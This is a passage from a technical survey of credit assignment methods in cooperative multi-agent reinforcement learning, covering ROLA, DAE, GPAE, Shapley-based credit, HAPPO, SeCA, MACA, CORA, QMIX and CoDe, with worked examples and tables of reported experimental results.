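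This makes the targets optimistic. If the next step is the robots' lifting decision, a plain softmax of the values 10, 0, 4 and 2 picks LL 99.7% of the time, while the current team picks it 40% of the time. Robot 1's local critic would estimate the next step's value at about 8 and robot 2's at about 7, although the current team can expect only 5.8. Xiao and colleagues regard this optimism as a strength because it steers the agents towards good joint actions that they rarely try. However, in tasks with several steps, it also keeps the local critics from estimating the average that would leave the mean gradient unchanged.

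With the extra critics, a team of five trains six value networks instead of one, each with a target copy. Computing the average over teammates exactly would require evaluating every joint action at every step. Xiao and colleagues present ROLA as the practical alternative, but a straightforward implementation of the softmax also needs the value of every joint action.

Experiments compared ROLA with other methods in four small tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, with 20 runs per method. In three tasks, the agents had to catch a moving target together, push boxes, or spread out to cover landmarks. In the fourth, each agent had its own landmark and its own reward. ROLA did best throughout, though in the fourth task it learned only slightly faster than independent actor-critic and a central V critic. COMA learned more slowly than the central V critic in box pushing, which fits the finding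 that individual credit can be noisy.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a method that computes the average over teammates exactly from the central critic. In theory this removes the same noise as ROLA does, but the method performed much worse in every task. They attribute this to the central critic's errors on joint actions that the team had seldom tried. If so, lower variance cannot fully explain ROLA's lead, and part of it must come from the separate critics or the optimistic targets. The methods also explored differently, since several competitors kept the settings of their published code.

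### Crediting several steps: Difference Advantage Estimation

The calculations so far assume exact values. In practice, COMA and ROLA compute advantages entirely from learned critics. GAE also uses real rewards, but it gives every agent the same advantage. *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2022) and *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) combine GAE's sum over several steps with separate credit for each agent.

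Difference Advantage Estimation, or DAE, subtracts part of a difference reward at each step. Let r̄ᵢ,ₜ be the average reward at step t if agent i redrew its action from its policy while its teammates' actions stayed fixed. A learned model has to estimate it. As Kim and colleagues restate the method, agent i's advantage is

Âᵢ,ₜ = Σ (γλ)ᵏ [ rₜ₊ₖ − βᵏ⁺¹ r̄ᵢ,ₜ₊ₖ + γVₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − Vₜ₊ₖ ], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

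With β = 0 this is ordinary GAE. Raising β filters out more of the reward the team would have received regardless of the agent's choice.

The subtraction causes no bias at the current step, but at later steps it causes the same bias as Castellini and colleagues' sums of difference rewards, because the agent's earlier action may have affected the amount subtracted.

The scout example from the discussion of difference rewards shows the size of the bias. Suppose the scout can lead the team to a rich site, where the team collects 10 at the next step whatever the scout does then, or to a poor site, where the team collects 2. The team collects 8 more if the scout chooses the rich site, but with γ = λ = 1, DAE credits the scout with a difference of only 8(1 − β²), which is 6 for β = 0.5 and 0 for β = 1.

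When β is below 1, the factor βᵏ⁺¹ shrinks quickly as k grows. If the reward from the site arrived ten steps later and β were 0.5, the scout would lose less than 0.1% of its credit. DAE therefore mainly undervalues effects that appear within a few steps. For later rewards, it behaves almost like GAE and keeps the noise from teammates. Li and colleagues describe β as trading off credit assignment against policy bias.

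They report that DAE substantially outperformed other advantage estimators. Kim and colleagues found much smaller gains with their own implementation, which they wrote because no public code was available. It beat MAPPO on nine of twelve tasks, mostly by narrow margins, and did clearly worse on one. Their implementation may differ from the original, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

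### Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation

Kim and colleagues' own method, GPAE, avoids DAE's bias by changing the value function instead of the reward. A network learns COMA's baseline, written Bᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ), directly from the state and the teammates' actions. GPAE then uses Bᵢ in place of V in the temporal-difference errors,

δᵢ,ₜ = rₜ + γBᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − Bᵢ,ₜ,

and adds them up with the same weights as GAE.

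If λ = 1, the later values cancel in pairs and leave the return minus Bᵢ,ₜ. This gives the correct mean gradient even if the network's predictions are wrong, because Bᵢ,ₜ does not depend on agent i's current action. With exact values, the mean is correct for every λ because the average of Bᵢ,ₜ₊₁ over the teammates' next actions is the team's value V. The scout therefore gets its full 8. With learned values and λ below 1, errors in later predictions can bias the gradient, as in GAE.

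GPAE never needs a value for an action that agent i did not take, which removes one of COMA's main weaknesses. It also works with continuous actions because the network needs only one output. But in a single decision with exact values, its advantage is identical to COMA's. The robots' variances would again be 0.64 and 3.40, so GPAE does not reduce the noise from a lopsided policy.

The later values also add some noise, because Bᵢ,ₜ₊₁ varies with the teammates' next actions. If all values were exact, using V for the later steps and Bᵢ only for the current step would give the same mean with equal or lower variance, but it would require a second network.

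GPAE can also reuse recent batches, which requires a correction for how far the policies have changed since. Let ρᵢ be the probability that agent i now gives its stored action, divided by the probability it gave that action originally, and let ρ₋ᵢ be the product of its teammates' ratios. GPAE replaces λ at each later step with

cᵢ = λ × min(1, ρᵢ × min(η, ρ₋ᵢ)),

where η is a constant slightly above 1. Suppose that ρᵢ is 0.9, ρ₋ᵢ is 1.5 and η is 1.05. Multiplying all the ratios and cutting the result off at 1 would give a factor of 1, which hides the change in agent i's policy. The formula gives 0.945. If ρ₋ᵢ were 0.5 instead, the factor would be 0.45, whereas a correction based only on agent i's own ratio would stay at 0.9 and trust outdated team behaviour too much. The cut-offs keep the variance down but introduce a bias of their own.

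### What GPAE's experiments measured

In one test, Kim and colleagues took a battle with three marines a side and made one marine stop at random with a probability of 5%. They then compared its advantage at that moment with the average of its two teammates'. All the methods used the same PPO-style updates and differed only in the advantage:

| Estimator | Gap between the teammates' advantage and the stopped marine's | Win rate |
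|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.00 | 54% |
| DAE | 0.01 | 57% |
| COMA | 0.02 | 41% |
| GPAE, fresh data | 0.05 | 60% |
| GPAE, reused data | 0.13 | 63% |

COMA penalised the stopped marine more than DAE did but won the fewest battles. Kim and colleagues attribute this to COMA's reliance on one-step estimates, which are prone to large errors. They treat a larger gap as a sign of better credit assignment, but the true gap is unknown, and stopping briefly may sometimes do little harm.

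The main comparison covered six StarCraft-like battles and six simulated robots, with five runs per method. The table gives the average win percentages in the battles after 10 million steps of training:

| Battle | COMA | MAPPO | DAE | GPAE, fresh data | GPAE, reused data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 87.3 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 93.7 |
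| 10 marines against 11 | 1.3 | 36.4 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 98.5 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 80.4 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 5 units, varied teams | 54.0 | 75.2 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| 10 units, varied teams | 47.4 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 75.0 |

The fresh-data column is the fairest test of the advantage estimate, because MAPPO and DAE also trained on fresh data. GPAE beat MAPPO on all twelve tasks in that column, by 1 to 11 percentage points in the battle tasks and by 6% to 43% in return on the robot tasks. GPAE took at most 6% longer to train than MAPPO with GAE. These results are good evidence for individual credit, but the smaller differences are uncertain because each task had only five runs.

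The largest gains came from reusing data. In the battle of stalkers and zealots, GPAE won 6.1% of the time with fresh data and 74.9% with reused data and no correction. The correction raised this to 87.3%. It mattered more with five marines against six, where the win rate was 34.5% without a correction, 58.6% with only the agent's own ratio, 44.4% with the joint ratio and 93.7% with the combined formula. MAPPO did not reuse data in the main comparison, so its large deficit there is weak evidence about the quality of its advantage estimates.

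The method worked well with η values from 1.0 to 1.1 on both maps that Kim and colleagues tested, and they call it robust to the choice of η. But with five marines against six, raising η from 1.1 to 1.15 cut the win rate from 93.1% to 39.4%.

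## Crediting agents whose actions depend on one another

COMA changes one agent's action at a time, so when two agents duplicate each other's work, it can give neither of them credit for the reward the team earned. Suppose a team earns 10 if at least one of two agents presses a button, and each agent presses half the time. In one episode both press. If agent 1 had not pressed, agent 2's press would still have earned the 10, so agent 1's counterfactual baseline is 10 and its advantage is 0. Agent 2's advantage is 0 for the same reason.

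Such an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more than one action was enough on its own to cause it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same effect for leave-one-out credit, which is the team's value minus its value without the agent. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent leaves the team's value unchanged, so every agent's credit is zero.

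### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory has a standard way to divide a joint result. It starts from a function v(C), the value that a group C of agents would achieve without the others. The agents join the group one by one in random order, and each gets the amount by which the value rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ], summed over all groups C that do not contain i

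Here n is the number of agents and |C| is the size of the group. The credits always add up to the value of the whole team minus the value of the empty group.

With the button, v is 0 for the empty group and 10 for every other group. Whoever joins first gets 10 and the other gets 0, so each agent's Shapley value is 5.

This calculation assumes that an absent agent does not press. Han, Lu and colleagues (2021) define v this way in *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control*, for robots whose joints are separate agents. They give the critic the real actions of the agents in the group and a default action for every other agent. An absent agent could instead redraw its action from its policy, as in COMA. The empty group then has value V = 7.5, because at least one agent presses in three episodes out of four. When both agents press, each one's Shapley value is then only 1.25.

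| Credit rule | Both press | Only this agent presses | Average for pressing | Average for not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| COMA | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Shapley, absent agents redraw | 1.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Shapley, absent agents do not press | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |

### Fair shares and policy gradients

Pressing raises the team's expected value from 5 to 10, given how often the other agent presses. The first three rules reproduce this difference of 5, so they give the correct mean gradient. COMA's zero is therefore correct as one sample of the gradient. Neither action changed the outcome in that episode, and COMA assigns credit in episodes where the other agent did not press.

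The fourth rule overstates the benefit of pressing by half. It measures what share of the 10 each agent deserves compared with a team that does nothing. Giving each agent 5 is a sensible way to divide a bonus, but the rule can favor the wrong action when used as a learning signal. Suppose that every press also reduces the team's reward by 6, so that the team gets −2 if both press, 4 if one does and 0 if neither does. If the other agent presses half the time, the team averages 1 when an agent presses and 2 when it doesn't, so each agent should press less. But the Shapley value with "do not press" as the default averages 1.5 for pressing and 0 for not pressing, so it makes each agent press more. Two agents that share one policy would settle on pressing 80% of the time, which gives the team an average reward of 0. The best shared policy presses 40% of the time and averages 1.6.

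The problem comes from the default action, not from averaging over groups. If absent agents redraw their actions, every term in the Shapley formula compares agent i's action with a redraw of that action, while some teammates keep their actions and the rest redraw theirs. Averaged over the teammates' actions, each term equals the local advantage Qᵢ(aᵢ) − V. The weights sum to 1, so with exact values this form of Shapley credit leaves the mean gradient unchanged. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of groups doubles with each extra agent.

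### How often leave-one-out and Shapley credit differ

If each action adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other actions are, leave-one-out and Shapley credit are equal. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a real system departs from this additive case. There, a language model writes five search queries for one request, an advertising system pools the adverts the queries retrieve, and only the pool as a whole receives a reward. The queries are five actions in one model's response rather than the actions of separate agents, but the question of credit is the same.

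Queries often compete for the same places. Suppose two queries find adverts worth 10 and 9 for a single place, so the pair is worth 10. Leave-one-out credit is 1 and 0, credit for each query on its own is 10 and 9, and the Shapley values are 5.5 and 4.5. Cheng and colleagues also prove that with four or more actions, the values of single actions, the full set and the full set minus one action do not generally determine the Shapley values. With four actions, for example, the values of pairs are missing.

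The researchers replayed the advertising auction for all 31 non-empty subsets of queries in each of 1,200 requests. In 64.4% of pairs, the two queries were redundant, meaning they were worth less together than the sum of their separate values. They were worth more than the sum in 7.4% of pairs and exactly the sum in 28.2%.

Training needs a faster estimate than an auction replay, so a fixed evaluator scored the subsets. Cheng and colleagues compared several credit rules based on this evaluator with Shapley values from the replays. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of credits have the same pattern:

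| Credit rule | Evaluator scores per request | Median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley (CASI) | 31 | 0.424 |
| Each query alone | 6 | 0.388 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 0.227 |

The comparison favours CASI somewhat, because the reference is itself a set of Shapley values. Leave-one-out also suffers because the evaluator's estimates of a query's effect matched the replays much less well when the other four queries were present (0.13) than when none were (0.50). With a second evaluator, single-query credit did as well as CASI (0.603 against 0.601).

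Policies trained with CASI reached an average replay value of 66.7 over five runs, against 55.0 with single-query credit and 43.3 when every query received the same advantage. The model scored 60.3 before this training, so the other two rules lowered its score. Cheng and colleagues did not report a policy trained with leave-one-out credit. CASI shifts its credits to sum to zero, caps them, and adds them to the shared advantage. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the resulting gradient is unbiased. CASI seems to have helped here, though all the training relied on one imperfect evaluator.

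### A trap that no baseline removes

In other tasks, an agent's change of action is worthless unless a teammate changes too. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 5 if both play A, 10 if both play B, and nothing if they differ. If agent 2 plays B with probability q, agent 1 can expect 5(1 − q) from A and 10q from B. B is better only if q is above one third.

Suppose both agents play B 20% of the time. A is then worth 4 to each of them and B only 2. When both happen to play B, COMA gives each an advantage of 8, which correctly and strongly reinforces B, but this happens in only one episode out of 25. An agent that plays B usually does so alone, and its advantage is then −4. On average, B has an advantage of 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.6, so both agents learn to play A.

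Changing the baseline does not help, because every unbiased baseline gives the same expected gradient, which points towards A. More accurate credit does not help either, because each agent does better with A as long as the other mostly plays A. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. Agents come to prefer an action that does tolerably well with many of their teammates' actions over one that does best when teammates choose the matching action. The same problem occurs in the Climb Game, where agents settled for a payoff of 5 instead of 11.

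Agents that start with even odds avoid the trap here, but the margin is smaller for a larger team. If five agents must all agree, the threshold for B rises from 33% to about 46%. Agents caught in the trap need more exploration, a lucky run of samples or an update designed to depart from the expected gradient to leave it.

### Crediting agents in sequence

One can also evaluate the agents one after another, taking earlier agents' actions as given and averaging over those of later agents. In the lifting example, the joint action WL (robot 1 waits, robot 2 lifts) has a value of 4 and a shared advantage of −1.8. If robot 1 goes first, its waiting lowers the team's expected value from 5.8 to 3.6, a credit of −2.2, and robot 2's lift then raises it to 4, a credit of +0.4. If robot 2 goes first, its lift raises the expected value from 5.8 to 7 (+1.2), and robot 1's waiting then lowers it to 4 (−3).

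The two robots' credits add up to −1.8 in either order. The last robot in each order gets its COMA advantage, and the first gets the advantage an exact local critic would give it. The robots' average credits over the two orders, −2.6 and +0.8, are their Shapley values when absent agents redraw their actions.

The advantage decomposition lemma states this for any team. Number the agents in any order, and let Q(s, a₁, …, aⱼ) be the expected value when the first j agents take these actions and the rest follow their policies. Then

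A(s, a) = Σ [ Q(s, a₁, …, aⱼ) − Q(s, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁) ], summed over j = 1, …, n.

For j = 1, the subtracted term is V(s). Each later subtracted term cancels the value added just before it, so the sum is Q(s, a) − V(s). *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the HAPPO algorithm, stresses that the lemma holds for every cooperative task, whether or not the team's value splits into separate values for each agent.

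The lemma also shows how to find a better joint action. If each agent in turn picks an action whose credit is positive given the earlier agents' choices, the joint action has a positive advantage.

### HAPPO: updating one agent at a time

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the policies themselves. It begins with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if their choices differ, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. If each agent currently chooses 0 more than 60% of the time, each can do better by switching to 1. But if both switch at once, the team gets −1. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 takes this into account, agent 2 stays with 0 and the team gets 2.

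HAPPO runs as follows:

1. The agents collect a batch of experience, and a central V critic provides one shared advantage per time step through generalised advantage estimation.
2. The program draws a random order of the agents.
3. The first agent updates its policy with the clipped PPO objective and the shared advantage.
4. The program multiplies each advantage by the new probability of the first agent's action divided by the old one. The second agent updates its policy with these reweighted advantages.
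5. Each later agent does the same, using the product of all the earlier agents' ratios.

Suppose robot 1 updates first and raises its probability of lifting from 0.5 to 0.6. Robot 2's advantage then rises from 4.2 to 5.04 after LL and from −1.8 to −1.44 after WL. Its average advantage for lifting rises from 1.2 to 1.8, which is correct because lifting is worth 7.6 with the new robot 1. But robot 2 still gets a negative signal after WL. HAPPO coordinates the updates but doesn't separate the agents' contributions in individual samples.

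Zhong and colleagues prove that an idealised version never lowers the expected return, and that its policies converge towards Nash equilibria, in which no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. The proof assumes that agents observe the state. The idealised version penalises policy changes, with a weight of 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage. For γ = 0.99 that factor is 39,600, which would allow only tiny steps, so HAPPO uses clipping instead, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also does not rule out the trap, because both agents playing A is a Nash equilibrium, where one agent switching to B alone would reduce the reward from 5 to 0.

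Zhong and colleagues compared their sequential methods with simultaneous ones on simulated robots, dexterous hands, football and StarCraft. They found that the sequential methods had a larger advantage when the agents differed more. In StarCraft, where units are often alike, HAPPO did about as well as MAPPO or better.

### SeCA: using the sequence as credit

SeCA gives each agent its own term from the decomposition lemma, whereas HAPPO only reweights a shared advantage. Zang, He and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sequential Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of SeCA's advantage is never higher than that of COMA's. For example, if robot 1 comes first, the variance of its advantage falls from 7.4 under COMA to 4.84 under SeCA. The last agent's advantage is the same under both methods.

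With exact values, every agent order gives the same mean gradient, so SeCA does not escape the A-and-B trap. When both agents play B 20% of the time and both choose it, the joint advantage of 6.4 splits into −1.6 for the first agent and +8 for the second. The negative share discourages the first agent from playing B, even though the agents have just taken the best joint action.

Averaging over the later agents' actions exactly would take a huge number of critic evaluations. Zang and colleagues feed the critic the later agents' action probabilities instead of actions, so n agents need only n + 1 evaluations per step. This is an approximation, because the critic is a neural network trained on actual actions, and its output for a mixture of actions need not equal the average of its outputs for the separate actions.

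SeCA also learns the order of the agents. After each episode, it estimates each agent's contribution from the critic's gradients along it and puts the largest contributors first. On MMM2, a very hard StarCraft map, SeCA learned faster and more steadily with this order than with a fixed random one. The order should not affect the mean gradient, so the difference presumably comes from noise and critic errors.

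Zang and colleagues tested SeCA on six StarCraft maps, with five runs each. It was the only method to reach a 100% win rate on 3s5z, where each team has three stalkers and five zealots. COMA and a method based on Shapley values failed even on the two easy maps that all the other methods solved. Zang and colleagues also gave COMA their new network, which alone greatly improved its results on the MMM2 map. The sequential advantage therefore accounts for only part of SeCA's lead over the original COMA, though adding it made learning faster and steadier.

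### MACA: redrawing several agents' actions

COMA's baseline averages over one agent's possible actions, while the team value V averages over those of all agents. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Xie (2025) point out that a baseline can average over the actions of any group that includes the agent being evaluated. Their method, MACA, is meant for tasks where different rewards need different numbers of agents. In their example, agents A, B and C carry a fridge together while D does nothing.

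Suppose the team earns 10 only if all three agents lift the fridge, and each independently lifts half the time. When all three lift, redrawing only A's action gives a baseline of 5 and an advantage of 5. Redrawing all three actions gives a group baseline of 1.25 and an advantage of 8.75. If A lifts and a partner does not, the advantages are 0 and −1.25 respectively. Averaged over the partners' actions, A's advantage for lifting is 1.25 with either baseline, but the group baseline gives a stronger signal when all three lift and a small penalty when a partner does not. Both baselines hold D's action fixed, so any separate reward that D earns cancels out, which would not happen with V as the baseline.

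MACA subtracts a weighted average of three baselines. One redraws only the agent's action, another redraws the whole team's actions, and the third redraws the actions of the agent and its closest partners. The critic is a transformer encoder that takes all the agents' observations as input, and an agent's closest partners are those to which its attention weight exceeds a threshold. An evolutionary search sets the baselines' weights according to how much the return rises after an update. None of the baselines changes the mean gradient, so the A-and-B trap remains.

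Zhao and Xie noticed the problem with feeding probabilities to a critic, and use a linear final layer so that the output for a mixture of actions equals the average output. However, in any given state, such a layer can only add up separate contributions from the agents' actions. It cannot represent the fridge example, where lifting is worth something only if the others lift. In tests, a more flexible final network did no better, with win rates of 84% and 65% on two maps, compared with 87% and 76% for the linear layer.

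All the methods in the main comparison used the same training framework, with five runs each. The table gives average win percentages:

| Battle | MACA | MAPPO | HAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 93.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 Protoss units a side, varied teams | 75.8 | 53.0 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 Terran units a side, varied teams | 75.0 | 40.0 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
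| 10 Zerg units a side, varied teams | 62.9 | 39.8 | 17.5 | 1.0 |

Training on the first map took 16.7 hours with MACA, 15.1 with MAPPO and 15.9 with HAPPO, so neither MACA's extra baselines nor HAPPO's sequential updates added much training time with five agents. MACA's critic has about 240,000 parameters, 45% more than MAPPO's.

The new critic accounts for little of the gain. With only the whole-team baseline, MACA won 79% of battles on the first map and 56% on the Protoss map, close to MAPPO's results. Removing any one baseline lowered the win rate by 9 to 23 percentage points. With only the individual baseline, which makes the method essentially COMA, the win rate fell below 1% on both maps. Since all these baselines should give the same mean gradient, such a large gap suggests problems with noise or value estimation more than with crediting the wrong agents.

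### CORA: dividing the advantage among coalitions

Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, borrow a different idea from game theory. The core is the set of all ways to divide a total so that no group of agents gets less than the group is worth by itself. Their method, CORA, defines the advantage of a coalition C as the expected value when its members take their chosen actions and the others redraw theirs, minus V. It then looks for individual credits Aᵢ that meet two conditions:

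- The credits of all the agents add up to the shared advantage.
- The credits of each coalition C add up to at least A_C − ε.

Often no division of credit satisfies every coalition, so CORA allows a shortfall of up to ε. It makes ε as small as possible and adds a small penalty for unequal credits, so that one agent does not receive everything.

In one example from the CORA paper, two agents try new actions and the shared advantage is −5. Agent 1's action alone has an advantage of 5, and agent 2's alone has −5. Using the shared advantage discourages both actions equally. With ε = 2.5, CORA gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5, so it preserves agent 1's promising action. COMA would give them 0 and −10.

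CORA does not remove the A-and-B trap, although Ji and colleagues present it as an answer to relative overgeneralisation. Suppose again that each agent plays B 20% of the time and that all values are exact. CORA gives each agent 3.2 when both play B, and gives −2.8 to an agent that plays B alone. B's average credit is therefore 0.2 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.8 = −1.6, the same as under COMA. This is because, with two agents, CORA's credits equal the Shapley values with redrawn actions whenever some shortfall is unavoidable, and in this symmetrical game they are equal in the remaining cases too.

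In other games, CORA changes the mean gradient. For the two lifting robots, robot 2's average credit is 1.4 for lifting and −4.15 for waiting, instead of the correct 1.2 and −4.8. The penalty for unequal credits causes this bias when several ways of dividing the credit are acceptable for both robots.

CORA also needs the most computation of these methods. At each time step it evaluates about half of all coalitions, averaging over up to 64 sampled sets of actions for each with two Q critics, and then solves a small optimisation problem. Five agents require 15 coalitions and up to 1,920 critic evaluations, while ten require 511 coalitions and up to about 65,000 evaluations. Ji and colleagues prove that the number of sampled coalitions needed to satisfy most of the conditions grows only about linearly with the team. In a test with five agents, sampling 10 or 15 of the 30 coalitions gave competitive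 results. They also built a critic that models the agents' actions in pairs, which gives the averages exactly without sampling.

The CORA experiments used five or eight runs per method. CORA learned faster and reached higher rewards than the other methods in random matrix games, including some with 5 to 15 separate reward peaks surrounded by penalties. It also did best on five StarCraft maps, three football tasks and four of five simulated robots, with HAPPO slightly ahead on the fifth. Since exact CORA credits do not remove the trap even in the simplest two-agent case, CORA's success in the games with many peaks may come from steadier updates or from its bias. The StarCraft experiments compared CORA only with MAPPO and HAPPO, which both start from a shared advantage, so they do not show whether dividing credit by the core works better than an individual advantage that takes less computation,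 such as SeCA's.

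## Splitting a team value into agent values: QMIX, CoDe, VDAC and DOP

COMA and most of its successors learn a value for the whole team and then work out how much of it to credit to each agent. Value decomposition builds that division into the value function. Each agent has its own value network, and a formula combines the agents' values into a team value. Training compares only the team value with the shared reward, so the agents' values have no targets of their own. Instead, training adjusts them to make the team value more accurate, which is how credit is divided among the agents.

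The simplest formula is a sum. Value decomposition networks (VDN) write the team's value as

Q(h, a) = Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), summed over the agents.

QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a more flexible mixing network. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that QMIX can represent every team value that VDN can, and more.

### How QMIX trains the agents

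In QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, each agent's network takes the agent's own history and outputs a value for each of the agent's actions. A mixing network takes the values of the chosen actions and outputs the team value, Q_tot. Other networks compute the mixing network's weights from the state, and QMIX forces these weights to be non-negative. Q_tot therefore never decreases when an agent's value rises, although the state can change how much each agent's value affects Q_tot.

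Because of this restriction, the joint action with the highest team value is the one in which every agent picks its own highest-valued action. Researchers call this property Individual-Global-Max, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) describes the monotonic restriction as a way to preserve it. After training, each agent chooses actions using its own values and needs neither the mixer nor an actor.

The property also makes training cheaper. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) gives the standard temporal-difference loss:

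L = E[ (r + γQ⁻_tot(h′, a*) − Q_tot(h, a))² ]

Here Q⁻_tot comes from a target network, and a* consists of each agent's best next action. For ten agents with five actions each, QMIX finds a* by comparing 50 agent values instead of the values of 9,765,625 joint actions. Unlike COMA's critic, QMIX is meant to learn the value of a team that always picks its best joint action.

This loss trains the mixer and all the agent networks. Each agent's network receives the error multiplied by the slope of Q_tot with respect to that agent's value. Suppose Q_tot = 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂ in some state, and the target is 3 higher than the prediction. Then agent 1 gets a signal of 2 × 3 = 6 and agent 2 gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, leaving out the factor of 2 from squaring the error. The mixer's weights change too, so the division of credit shifts during training.

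The two signals can differ in size but never in sign, because no slope is negative. In the two-robot example, suppose robot 1 waits while robot 2 lifts. If the network predicted 5.8 and the result is 4, QMIX lowers both robot 1's value for waiting and robot 2's value for lifting, whereas COMA would give robot 2 a small positive advantage. QMIX separates individual credit only over many samples, as a regression separates the effects of several inputs, and only if the agents' actions vary separately. If the robots had always lifted together or waited together, it would be impossible to tell from the data which robot mattered.

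### What a monotonic mixer cannot represent

With non-negative weights, the ranking of an agent's actions cannot depend on what its teammates do at the same moment. In the lifting task, the correct ranking does depend on this, because robot 1 should lift if robot 2 lifts (10 against 4) and wait if robot 2 waits (2 against 0). The table shows the closest fits when joint actions occur as often as they do under the robots' current policies.

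| Robot 1, robot 2 | True value | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotonic fit (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, lift | 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Lift, wait | 0 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Wait, lift | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Wait, wait | 2 | −1.2 | 1 |

QMIX's fit is much closer, and both methods correctly rank lifting together first. In other games the restriction leads to the wrong choice. One example is the earlier game in which two agents earn 5 if both play A, 10 if both play B, and nothing if they differ. If each agent independently plays B in 20% of the training data, the best monotonic fit gives AA its true value of 5 but puts the other three outcomes, including BB, at about 1.1, so both agents choose A. If each plays B half the time, the best fit values BB at 10 and everything else at 1.7, so both choose B. The switch comes when B makes up about 26% of each agent's actions. For the policy gradient it comes at 33%, so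 QMIX needs somewhat less exploration to reach BB, but it can still settle on AA.

The later method QTRAN relaxes the restriction. *Coordination Matters* explains that QTRAN learns an unrestricted value for joint actions and adds constraints that keep the agents' separate choices consistent with that value. This brings back the difficulty of learning a value for every joint action.

The restriction applies only to simultaneous actions that an agent cannot foresee. If robot 1 has seen robot 2 take hold of the load, robot 1's history includes that observation, so its network can rank lifting higher. A message about what robot 2 intends to do could have the same effect.

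### CoDe: messages about intentions

*CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds such messages to QMIX and handles those that arrive late. Delays can last longer than one decision step, so an agent may have to act on what a teammate sent several steps ago. In the paper's tests of existing methods on StarCraft battles, such delays could make a team perform worse than one that did not communicate. Agents in CoDe therefore send information about what they are going to do, which goes out of date more slowly than information about their present situation.

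Each agent first compresses its history into a vector. An encoder combines this with the agent's previous action and produces a second vector, the intent. Three losses shape it:

- The inference loss trains a decoder to predict the agent's next several actions from the intent, so the intent has to contain information about them.
- The continuity loss rewards similarity between intents at neighbouring time steps.
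- An auxiliary loss is meant to keep the intents varied, because the continuity loss alone could make them too uniform.

A message contains the sender's identity, its intent, its compressed history and the time of sending. The receiver compares its own intent with each sender's and gives more attention to senders whose intents are relevant to it. It multiplies each attention weight by a discount factor raised to the power of the message's age. Suppose the factor is 0.9, and a message that is five steps old has a weight of 0.6 while a new one has a weight of 0.4. The older message's weight falls to 0.35, so the new message counts for more. The agent feeds the weighted messages and its own information into its value network and uses the resulting values to pick an action.

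CoDe's training loss is QMIX's temporal-difference loss plus the intent losses and a term that concentrates the attention weights. Training assumes that messages arrive immediately, so the discount for message age matters only after training. CoDe has no policy network and computes no agent-specific advantage. Its credit assignment comes entirely from the QMIX mixer, which Song and colleagues say could be replaced with VDN or another decomposition. The new parts of CoDe affect the information an agent has when it acts.

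### CoDe's results with and without delay

Song and colleagues compared CoDe with plain QMIX and six communication methods. The tests without communication delay covered eight maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), two tasks in Google Research Football, and two versions of Hallway, where four or five agents move along separate tracks and must all reach the goal at the same moment. CoDe learned quickly and performed well on nearly all the StarCraft maps, had high scoring rates in both football tasks, and did very well in Hallway, where knowing a teammate's next moves is especially useful.

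The published results with delay cover only StarCraft and four of the other communication methods. These are the average win percentages when every message arrives five steps late:

| Battle | CoDe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 overseer and 2 roaches against 4 reapers | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| 1 overseer and 10 banelings against 1 roach | 49.8 | 46.7 |
| 5 zealots against 1 ultralisk | 68.6 | 61.3 |
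| 5 marines a side on a large map | 29.7 | 25.4 |
| 1 colossus and 4 zealots against 1 ultralisk | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots against 1 ultralisk | 87.3 | 32.8 |

Across four delay settings, two fixed and two varying, CoDe came first in 20 of 24 comparisons. Many of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. The very large leads are on the last two maps in the table, which Song and colleagues designed themselves. The delay results also leave out plain QMIX. QMIX sends no messages, so delay cannot affect it, and including it would have shown whether CoDe's late messages were still better than none.

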